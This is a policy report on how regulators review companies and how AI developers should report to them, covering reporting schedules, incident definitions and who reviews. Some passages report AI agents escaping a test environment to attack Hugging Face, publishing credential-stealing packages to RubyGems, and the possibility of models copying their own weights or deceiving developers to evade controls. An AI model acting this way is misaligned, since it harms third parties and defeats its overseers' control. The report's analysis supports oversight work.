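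Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken an earlier FTC privacy order. Under the new terms, the FTC can approve or remove the assessor who reviews the company's privacy programme, and the assessor must not rely mainly on management's word. In 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme. The new instructions probably helped the assessor find them, though public scrutiny of Facebook had also grown. Nobody appears to have compared companies under FTC orders with similar companies that have none, so it is unclear whether the orders reduce breaches.

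### Bank supervision and Silicon Valley Bank

American bank supervisors can order a bank to stop "unsafe or unsound" practices, a phrase Congress has never defined. Examiners record problems as formal findings, called "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". A finding stays open until the examiners accept that the bank has fixed the problem.

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of the bank. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision,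 blamed the bank's managers first, but added that his supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

Six of the open findings on the Federal Reserve's list concerned liquidity, a bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back. Supervisors had opened all six in November 2021, sixteen months before the run. About thirteen concerned computer systems and data security, the oldest from June 2019. Only one dealt with how the bank modelled interest rates, and supervisors raised it in November 2022, eight months after rates began to rise.

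Supervisors moved slowly for several reasons. In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its stricter form of supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for this bank by at least three years. When the bank crossed the new threshold in 2021, nobody had planned the handover between teams. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Supervisors dropped a planned agreement with the bank on its computer systems because they expected policymakers not to pursue it. The Federal Reserve's supervision staff also shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the industry's assets grew by 37%. Officials in Washington, who graded the San Francisco supervisors every year, also missed the problem and gave them one of the top two marks each time.

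A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) drew a different lesson from Barr's. He compared the examinations to management consulting and argued that supervisors already had considerable powers but needed to direct them at the core financial risks. The findings support the witness on interest rates, because examiners spent far more effort on passwords and access controls. They support Barr on liquidity, since examiners identified the right problem early but didn't make the bank fix it. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make examiners look at both future risks and current financial indicators.

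Policy has since moved toward the witness's view. In October 2025, two other federal bank regulators proposed to define an unsafe or unsound practice as an imprudent one that has materially harmed a bank's finances or probably will, and to limit formal findings similarly. That autumn, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus on material financial risks. These changes could spare banks many minor findings. But examiners would have to show that harm was likely before raising a problem, and the Federal Reserve's reviewers had attributed some of the delay at Silicon Valley Bank to a higher burden of proof.

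A single bank failure can't show whether supervision works, because the failures it prevents go unseen. A better test came in 1983, when the agency that oversaw savings and loan associations in Texas and four neighbouring states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners left instead of moving. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared lenders in those five states with similar lenders elsewhere. With fewer examinations, lenders in the five states took more risk and more of them failed. The move had nothing to do with the lenders' condition, so this is strong evidence that examination restrains firms.

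*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state examiners who take turns at many banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, although both rated the same banks on the same scale. Different reviewers can therefore apply the same vague standard quite differently.

### Offshore platforms and nuclear reactors in Britain

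On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the platform's system of work permits had broken down in practice and that government inspections had been too superficial to reveal it. Since 1992 offshore operators have had to write a safety case that identifies the major hazards and argues that they have reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. They can't operate until the regulator accepts the case. The case is reviewed every five years, and inspectors visit between reviews.

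No platform accident in British waters since Piper Alpha has been nearly as severe. That is weak evidence for safety cases, because accidents on this scale were rare before 1988 too. The government also moved enforcement away from the energy department, which promoted oil production, and a simple 1989 rule required operators to fit emergency valves to their pipelines. The valves alone might have prevented a repeat. Between 2004 and 2007, inspectors checked safety-critical equipment on about 100 installations and found poor maintenance on many of them, although all needed an accepted safety case to operate.

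Nuclear operators face closer control. Besides the ten-yearly review, they must shut each reactor every few years for inspection and get the regulator's consent to restart it. In 2018 an inspection at Hunterston B in Scotland found more cracks in one reactor's graphite core than its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut for over two years, until the regulator accepted a new safety case and allowed about six more months of operation. The owner closed the station in January 2022.

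The review clearly changed what the company did. The cracks could be counted, the regulator employed people who understood graphite, and the company couldn't earn money from the reactor without permission. Nobody knows whether the shutdown prevented an accident, and the new safety case allowed more cracks than the old one.

### Australia's age limit for social media

Of the five regimes, Australia's is most like the AI laws because it is new and applies to rich technology companies whose products change quickly. The duty took effect on 10 December 2025, and the next day the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, demanded information from platforms. The notice to Kick, a streaming service, appears in eSafety's *Notice requiring you to provide information* (2026).

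By March 2026 the regulator had sent 23 such notices to ten platforms. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 300,000 others by early March. The regulator warned that these were counts of accounts, not children, and don't establish that a platform took reasonable steps. In its survey of 898 parents, the share whose child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. But about seven in ten of those whose child had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok said the child was still on the platform, and the most common explanation was that the platform had never asked for proof of age.

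The regulator's staff also found faults that counting accounts would not reveal. At least one platform invited children who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check. Platforms that offered these children a facial scan were using a method known to be unreliable near that age. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although the recommended maximum is five. Others asked parents who reported their own child to prove the relationship, for example with a lawyer's letter.

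After the regulator raised these problems, some platforms limited the number of attempts and made their reporting forms easier to find. The March report also criticized platforms that had not adopted Apple's signal for a phone user's age range, even though some of them had argued for years that app stores should do more to check ages. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram and wants app stores or operating systems to do the checking, announced on 9 November that it had begun using the signal. The regulator had asked for this change, though Meta may have had other reasons for making it.

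The law has made modest progress toward its purpose so far. A larger study of over 4,000 children, which eSafety published in July, found that the share of under-16s with accounts fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in three months, while the share using the platforms at all fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. The fall in account ownership ranged from nearly ten points on YouTube to 1.2 points on Facebook, according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*. Reuters' *Australia toughens kids' social media ban* (2026) reported a separate study of 408 adolescents, which found that 85% of those aged 12 to 15 were still on social media after three months. All these studies compare Australia before and after the law, and they cover only the first months, when the review had barely begun, so they are better evidence of the platforms' first efforts than of the effect of review.

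Enforcement has been slower than the regulator hoped. It had aimed to decide by mid-2026 whether to act against at least some of the five platforms it was investigating (Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube). To win a civil penalty, it has to prove that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, which means analysing what else the platform could have done, how well that would have worked and what it would have cost. The platforms hold much of this evidence. In September, Parliament gave the regulator stronger powers to demand documents and doubled the maximum penalty to A$99 million, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*. In an October interview, the communications minister said she expected court action against all five platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok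 for alleged breaches of ban*.

The government was still preparing its lawsuit on 4 November, when Australia's top court finished hearing Reddit's claim that the law restricts free speech (The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government*). The court has yet to rule. After nearly a year of notices, the regulator knows a good deal about what the platforms do, but no court has decided whether their conduct was reasonable.

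Under an earlier Australian scheme, the regulator, eSafety, told eight providers in July 2024, including Apple, Google and Meta, to report every six months for two years on how they tackle child sexual abuse. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2* says the government expects these companies to take "reasonable steps" to minimise such material. A company that doesn't answer a notice risks a fine of up to A$825,000 a day, according to AAP's *Tech behemoths lashed over child abuse protections*, but there is no fine for falling short of the expectations themselves.

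After the first round, the regulator, eSafety, saw minimal progress since its one-off reports of 2022 and 2023, and Apple and Google had not said how many trust and safety staff they had (eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*). The second round brought some progress. In July 2026, after the third, eSafety still found significant gaps, particularly on sexual extortion. The first round gave eSafety a baseline for measuring each company's progress, and the child welfare reviews in the United States never used baselines as well. But measuring a company's progress doesn't force it to do more.

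The same regulator got faster results from Roblox, a gaming platform popular with young children. It sent notices to four gaming companies in April 2026. In August Roblox signed a court-enforceable undertaking to make children's accounts private by default and to stop adults contacting children they don't know without a parent's consent. Orange City Life's *Kids at risk of grooming unless companies crack down* reports that other gaps remained across the four companies. Because the undertaking names particular measures, a court could decide whether Roblox had complied much more easily than whether it had been reasonable.

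### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies its yearly cycle to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. After each audit the company has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It publishes the documents later, with confidential parts removed. The first full set became public in late 2024.

Auditors could check the act's specific duties fairly easily, such as whether a platform gives users a reason when it removes a post. They had more trouble with the duty to reduce systemic risks, because no official benchmark set how much reduction was enough. In several audits, the auditor judged the platform against definitions the platform had supplied. An audit of this kind checks compliance with those definitions, even if the act seems to require a judgement of whether the platform's measures are adequate.

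The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, has done better when its own staff have investigated. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded users for watching videos. It had not first assessed the risks, which the act requires for major new features. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days and in August made a binding promise not to bring them back.

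In July 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Temu, an online marketplace, had underestimated the risk of illegal products. The Commission's test purchases had found unsafe baby toys and small electronics, while Temu's assessment relied on general information about the industry. But the first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaches of narrower duties, including the use of a misleading verification badge. Nobody appears to have measured whether the yearly cycle has reduced any of the harms it covers, and for most of them that may now be impossible without a baseline from before 2023.

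### Studies of firms that must plan but choose the means

Management-based laws make firms analyse their risks and write plans but let them choose what to do. In the 1990s fourteen American states passed such laws on toxic chemicals. Factories had to plan ways to use or release less of them, but generally didn't have to carry out the plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied the yearly figures that about 31,000 plants across the country had to give the federal government. Releases fell by roughly 30% more at plants under planning laws than at comparable plants elsewhere, but the difference disappeared after about six years.

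The study compared plants with and without the laws over the same years, so national trends such as cleaner technology can't explain the whole difference. However, states that passed the laws may have differed in other ways, and the plants reported their own releases, so some of the improvement could be a change in reporting. The effect plausibly faded because plants found the cheap improvements first and had few left after a few years.

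A California rule from 1991 requires nearly every employer to have a written programme for preventing injuries. RAND's *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012) found no clear benefit when inspectors only checked that the document existed. When inspectors went further and cited employers for failing to investigate accidents or train workers, injuries at those workplaces fell by more than 20% over the next two years. They did this in only about 5% of inspections. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, since a workplace that attracts a close inspection may just have had an unusually bad year.

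In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied high-risk workplaces that California had chosen for inspection at random, so the inspected firms shouldn't differ systematically from the rest. Injuries fell by 9.4% at inspected firms compared with similar eligible firms that the state hadn't picked, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. This is the best causal evidence here, though it concerns ordinary inspections and common injuries. The inspections also carried penalties for breaking specific rules, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of a vague duty.

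*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel 2010) studied American plants that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators often inspected them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. This last finding shouldn't persuade a legislature to give up sanctions, because regulators don't threaten firms at random and the threatened ones may have been less compliant to begin with.

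### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Review worked best where the reviewer and the firm could both count the problem, such as cracks in graphite or injuries at work. AI developers can't usefully count catastrophes, because the aim is to have none. They can measure how often testers get past a filter on biological questions, or how far a hired intruder gets in trying to steal a model. These measures are indirect evidence of safety, and a reviewer who concentrates on them can overlook other risks, as the bank examiners did when they focused on computer systems while interest rates rose.

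The need for skilled inspectors has the best causal support, from the office that moved to Dallas and the random inspections in California. This condition is only partly met for AI. Wills points out that companies can pay much more than governments, though a government can offer people a chance to make decisions that matter. There are so few frontier developers that a few dozen good people could at least cover them all.

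The successful reviewers also had evidence beyond the firm's own account. The Commission bought toys from Temu, and California's inspectors checked more than the written programme, whereas PwC relied mostly on Facebook's descriptions. An AI regulator could get independent evidence by running its own tests on a model. If the company provides access, this is easier than inspecting an oil platform.

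Regulators have the power to act in Europe, at least on paper, but mostly lack it in the American states. The Federal Reserve had all the power it needed over Silicon Valley Bank, but its staff hesitated to use it. A legislature that gives an AI regulator strong powers should also say when it expects officials to use them, or they may hesitate too.

The condition that AI developers most clearly fail is that the technology changes slowly. A nuclear regulator can wait ten years between full reviews because the reactor will have changed little, and inspections in between find cracks. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, faster than its supervisors could put together a new team. A frontier developer changes at least as quickly, so even a yearly review would often cover a model that the company had already replaced.

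## Deciding what developers report and how often

Officials can't choose a reporting schedule until they know what the reports will cover, because a company's models change faster than its safety policies. They also have to decide how much detail to demand and who may read the reports.

### What the reports should cover

A reviewer needs the safety framework to check anything else. But a company can leave its framework unchanged for a year while each new model is more dangerous than the last, so a reviewer who receives a report on the framework alone learns little about current risks.

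Reports on each model are more informative. In California, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. For most developers, the report only has to contain basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the statute on Public.law. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer must publish another report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a model, but its own framework determines how much modification counts. A company that makes small improvements every two weeks might never reach that threshold.

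A report at release also comes too late for risks from models used inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI described as "not intended for public release", according to the Institute for Law & AI. A report triggered by release would never have covered that model. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

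Incident reports depend less than other reports on the company's opinion of its own safety, but they cover only what has already gone wrong.

The newest candidate for reporting is progress in automating AI research. If models do more of the work of designing their successors, capabilities could grow faster while people understand less about how. Neither California's nor New York's law mentions the subject by name. In November 2026 a panel of experts recommended that California make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Computing power is easy to count, but a company would have to decide whether to include an engineer's coding assistant. A model can also make an important design decision using very little computing power. Officials would learn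 more if they also asked which decisions people still make, such as which experiments to run.

If a legislature could require only one report besides incident reports, the best subject would probably be how developers use their own models internally. Outsiders can test a released model, but not one that only the company's staff can use.

### How much detail, and for whom

The company with the biology model could report that testers found a slight benefit to novices and that it considers its filter adequate. An official couldn't tell from this whether the company used five testers or 500, how long they had, or how many of their attempts got past the filter. SB 53 mostly requires summaries like this. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

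Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must report much more. They must give a full report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's duties on model providers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Code expects results from tests of the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have made a serious effort to get its best performance.

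A short periodic report would be better than giving officials all the underlying evidence, which might include thousands of pages of test logs that nobody has time to read. The report would give the same few measurements each time, so that officials could see trends, and describe what has changed. Developers would also have to keep the underlying records and produce them on request. California requires developers to keep unredacted originals for five years, but only for documents they published with redactions.

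In California, the public can read developers' frameworks and transparency reports, while incident reports and internal-use summaries go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and are exempt from the public records act. Under the EU Code, the AI Office gets the full documents, and companies publish summaries only as far as the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risks. There is good reason to keep an incident report secret, because it may describe a weakness that other companies haven't fixed yet. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding out whether officials acted on the report.

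Other developers could make the quickest use of an incident report, but California's law doesn't let officials send it to them, even if their test environments have the same flaw. The state may share reports only with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The Institute for Law & AI recommends confidential alerts to companies that share a vulnerability. That seems an inexpensive improvement, and it would give companies a reason to want the reporting system to work.

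### The schedules in California, New York and the EU

California requires summaries of internal-use assessments every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". A developer could therefore tell the state that it will report once a year and leave officials to argue that this is unreasonable. New York also starts from three months, but the state office has to agree to any different schedule the developer requests, according to a close restatement of the act by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

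| Subject | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | As in California | Assess at least every 12 months, or sooner if its adequacy is in doubt |
| Each model | Report by release, and again for a substantially modified version | As in California | Report by release; update at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
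| Internal use | Summary every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | No separate periodic report |
| Incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred | Two to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

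In the two states, developers send the 24-hour report to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger, such as the police, which may not be the office that handles AI reports. Under the EU Code, the deadline depends on the type of incident. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

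California does not require such a follow-up. Under the statute, as published on the legal research site CounselStack, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report". The lack of a required follow-up probably matters more than the length of the first deadline. After 24 hours a company may know little more than that something went wrong, so a short deadline works best for a bare notice, with a fuller account due later. CalMatters reports that the November panel wants California to cut its 15-day deadline to 48 hours. Officials would then get the first warning sooner, but they would still have no right to a fuller account.

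### Choosing an interval

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates are closer to four months. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over *t* months.

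If a change happens at a random time, the next report comes, on average, half a reporting interval later. Officials then need time to respond. Suppose the developer takes a month to write the report and officials take another month to read it and send back findings.

| Interval between reports | Growth between reports if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Average wait for a report | Average wait for a finding |
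|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 0.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 3 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 6 months | 8 months |

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, then under yearly reporting they would handle tasks four times as long by the time an average change led to a finding. Under quarterly reporting, the tasks would be 1.8 times as long. Moving from yearly to quarterly reports shortens the average wait by four and a half months. Moving from quarterly to monthly shortens it by only one more month and triples the number of reports. Halving the time that the company and the regulator spend on each report would also save a month, and is probably easier for everyone.

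Task length is only a rough proxy for danger. A model that handles tasks twice as long isn't twice as dangerous, and a filter can become useless overnight when somebody publishes a way around it. But the calculation suggests that quarterly reports are about right for internal use and that yearly reports are too slow for anything that changes with the models. A yearly interval is more defensible for the framework if the company also reports changes as it makes them.

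The averages also assume that changes happen at random times. A company that knows its reporting dates can start using a risky new model internally the week after it files, and then doesn't have to mention the model until its next report. This is another reason to prefer New York's arrangement, in which the company needs permission to set its own dates.

### Event triggers

Even with quarterly reports, up to five months can pass between a change and a finding on it. The attack on Hugging Face happened in mid-July, so a company that reported at the end of each calendar quarter would have mentioned it about eleven weeks later. An event trigger would require a report within days.

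Existing laws use triggers that are easy to recognize, such as the release of a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold for systemic risk or the provider learns that it will. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a more demanding trigger for California. Developers would report quarterly on each category of catastrophic risk and on automated AI research, and would send an update within 24 hours whenever a risk "substantially exceeds the level last reported".

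The proposal covers the right kind of change, but the company has to judge what is substantial, and it will be tempted to delay reporting. A trigger would be firmer if both sides could check whether it had been met. For example, if the biology company's last report said that 2% of attempts got past the filter, a new report could fall due if a later test found more than 4%. Giving an internal model access to the internet could be another trigger.

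A trigger based on test results works only if somebody runs the tests. The EU Code therefore has signatories set points during development at which they run lighter tests. These points can depend on the time since the last test, the computing power used so far, or the number of people with access to the model.

Triggered reports can't replace scheduled ones, because a risk that grows slowly may never trigger a report. With triggers alone, a quarter without reports could also mean either that nothing happened or that an incident went unreported. If developers had to state in every quarterly report whether any incident had occurred, a company hiding one would have to make a false statement. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would then probably apply, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

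### How incidents go unreported

OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office. It did not report an earlier incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded the RubyGems repository with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It may or may not have reported a June breach of a government health portal in Australia. The RubyGems and Australian incidents became public only after the attack on Hugging Face.

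The Institute for Law & AI traces part of the problem to the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for some use, and did not adapt it when they added duties for the underlying models. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI may not have had to report the attack.

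The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches. One of their examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, so a breach can evidently count when the model is the attacker. The institute finds this reading persuasive because it fits the purpose of the duty. But neither document binds the courts, and a company that hasn't signed the Code could rely on the narrower text.

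The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, was involved in the attack alongside the internal model. The institute thinks Sol is a more natural basis for the duty to report than the internal model, and that the report then had to cover every model that played a significant part. If the next attack involves only internal models, a company could argue that it has no duty to report.

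The RubyGems report may be missing partly because the wording is unclear and partly because OpenAI did not understand until later what its agents had done. The institute wants the Commission to clarify the definition and confirm that it includes some near misses. It also suggests treating companies more leniently if they report everything, as aviation regulators do for people who report mistakes.

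California's definition is narrower still. A "critical safety incident" includes the theft of a frontier model's weights or a loss of control over the model, but only if someone dies or is injured. The other two categories are harm that meets the law's definition of catastrophic, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A foreign government could therefore steal the weights of the world's most capable model without the developer having to report it. The law also did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, an omission that the law's author, Scott Wiener, now calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

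The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to report certain events, including any theft of unreleased weights and any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. A company can recognize these events without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The institute would also cover all of a frontier developer's models, because SB 53 covers only those above the compute threshold. Public information doesn't show whether the internal model in the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold.

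**Late discovery.** A wider definition doesn't help if the company fails to notice the incident. Under all three regimes, the deadline runs from when the developer learns, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If he is right, a 72-hour deadline would have made little difference. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

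The institute recommends requiring developers to maintain "reasonable incident detection procedures". This duty is also open-ended, so somebody would have to review whether a company's detection was good enough. One practical check would be to stage a harmless escape during a test and see how long the company takes to notice.

A company could meet every reporting deadline in California's SB 53 and still give officials nothing they could test. An incident report needs only a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. The law doesn't authorize Cal OES to require a technical investigation. The internal-use summaries cover only the assessments the developer chose to carry out, so a company that tests less has less to report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal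 Standard* (2025) objects that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### California's first year of reports

Very little is public about what Cal OES has received since January 2026. Its web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal where developers can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and where the public can also report incidents. The office doesn't appear to have published a count of the incident reports or the summaries. Its first annual report is due from 1 January 2027 and only has to contain anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The statute doesn't require the report to mention the internal-use summaries, which may be more informative than the incident reports.

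If the first report lists no incidents, readers won't know whether there were none, whether companies missed them, or whether the incidents fell outside the definition. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to suspect the last. The public has learned about incidents in 2026 mostly from company statements, journalists and the victims of attacks.

The Attorney General's office has also had trouble getting information. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, and CBS News quotes him as calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to CyberScoop, the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively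 with Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations. It isn't clear what Bonta counts as an incident, and the claims CBS News describes, public nuisance and unfair competition, don't depend on SB 53's definition. But if even a quarter of the 80 were serious, the state's reporting system probably missed most of the incidents it should have caught.

Most of the parties now want a broader duty. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). In September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' November recommendations would expand incident reporting and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California,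 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills to carry out the recommendations.

### The cost of reporting

Suppose a quarterly report occupies ten people for four weeks. Four reports would then take 160 weeks of work a year, or about three and a half full-time staff. At $1 million each, which is generous even for this industry, they would cost $3.5 million, or 0.7% of revenue for the smallest company that the state laws count as large. The staffing and pay figures are invented, but the total would have to be about ten times higher before money became a strong objection. Scarce expertise is a better objection, because the ten people may be the only ones who understand the biology tests.

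Companies can often reuse documents they already write. California accepts a transparency report that is part of a larger document, such as the system card that many developers publish with a new model. A report with the same measurements each quarter takes less work after the first round, since the company can automate much of it.

One report could also serve several regulators. California and New York each let a state office designate a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and a developer can then meet its state incident-reporting duty by complying with the federal standard. A developer that chooses this route violates state law if it fails to meet the federal standard. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. California doesn't, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports from the companies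 it is supposed to monitor. California could adopt New York's requirement, which would add almost no burden for developers.

These provisions have had little effect, because Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. They also cover only incidents, so a developer still has to file separate internal-use summaries in each state. Regulators could agree on a common form without waiting for Congress. OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting, and the AI Act lets European officials share some of what they receive with American counterparts, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

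A common form would have to accommodate different definitions and deadlines. The simplest solution is for a company to follow the strictest definition and the strictest deadline, and send every regulator the same notice. The company would then report an attack like the one on Hugging Face to regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany within 72 hours, although two of the three may have no legal right to receive the report.

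## Choosing who does the reviewing

A notice that reaches regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany within 72 hours helps only if somebody there can tell whether it is accurate and whether the company responded well. A compliance review mostly takes access and patience, while an adequacy review also takes technical skill and the authority to tell a company that its promises were too weak. Governments could give either job to their own staff, to an auditor the developer hires, or to an independent verifier (a private body licensed by the government). Some AI companies have also offered to let outside evaluators work on their premises.

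| Reviewer | Example | Skill | Independence | Access | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State office | New York's, from 2027 | Used to examining companies, new to AI | High | Mostly what developers send | Makes rules; the Attorney General sues |
| EU regulator | EU AI Office | Growing | High | Can demand documents and test models | Fines and ordered changes |
| Standing supervisors | Bank examiners; none yet for AI | Depends on pay | At risk from daily contact | Very good | Whatever the statute grants |
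| Testing institute | UK AI Security Institute | High | High, but it needs companies' goodwill | Voluntary | None |
| Hired auditor | Illinois, from 2028 | Varies | Weak | Good on paper | None |
| Licensed verifier | The federal FRONTIER Act bill | Checked by the licensing office | Middling | Good on paper | Recommends fixes and alerts officials |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably high | Weak if the host can end the arrangement | Potentially the best | None |

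### Reviewers on the public payroll

The American states have given the work to existing departments. California's reports go to its emergency services office, and those in Illinois will go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Such agencies know how to respond to a disaster but have had little reason to hire people who can test a language model. New York chose its Department of Financial Services, which examines banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules on them since 2017, so its staff know how companies present themselves to inspectors. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) sees the three state laws as a coordinated set, to which New York contributes the oversight office and Illinois the audits. But the New York office will mostly see material that developers have written for it.

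The EU AI Office has much stronger powers, and the European Commission can appoint outside experts to test models for it. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a formal alert about a model. Companies that sign the Code of Practice normally have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company picks these evaluators, but the office can repeat their work.

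Britain's AI Security Institute is skilled, but it relies on companies' cooperation and can't order a delay. Testing also leaves some questions open. Testers who break the biology company's filter in an afternoon have shown that the filter is weak, but they can't tell whether the company knew. Americans for Responsible Innovation would therefore combine tests of models with examinations of companies. A test can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, and an examination can reveal that the company never ran the test.

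Standing supervisors could do both. Wills describes officials who interview staff at every level, sit in on internal meetings and learn about new capabilities before the public does. He expects companies to be more open if openness earns them lighter treatment, which seems right for a company with little to hide. But the slow response to Silicon Valley Bank suggests that supervisors with good access may not always act on what they find. No AI law has yet created supervisors of this kind.

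### Auditors the developer hires

Illinois was the first state to make frontier developers hire outside auditors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The yearly compliance audits start in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract technical experts in frontier safety. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, which hardly exist yet for this subject.

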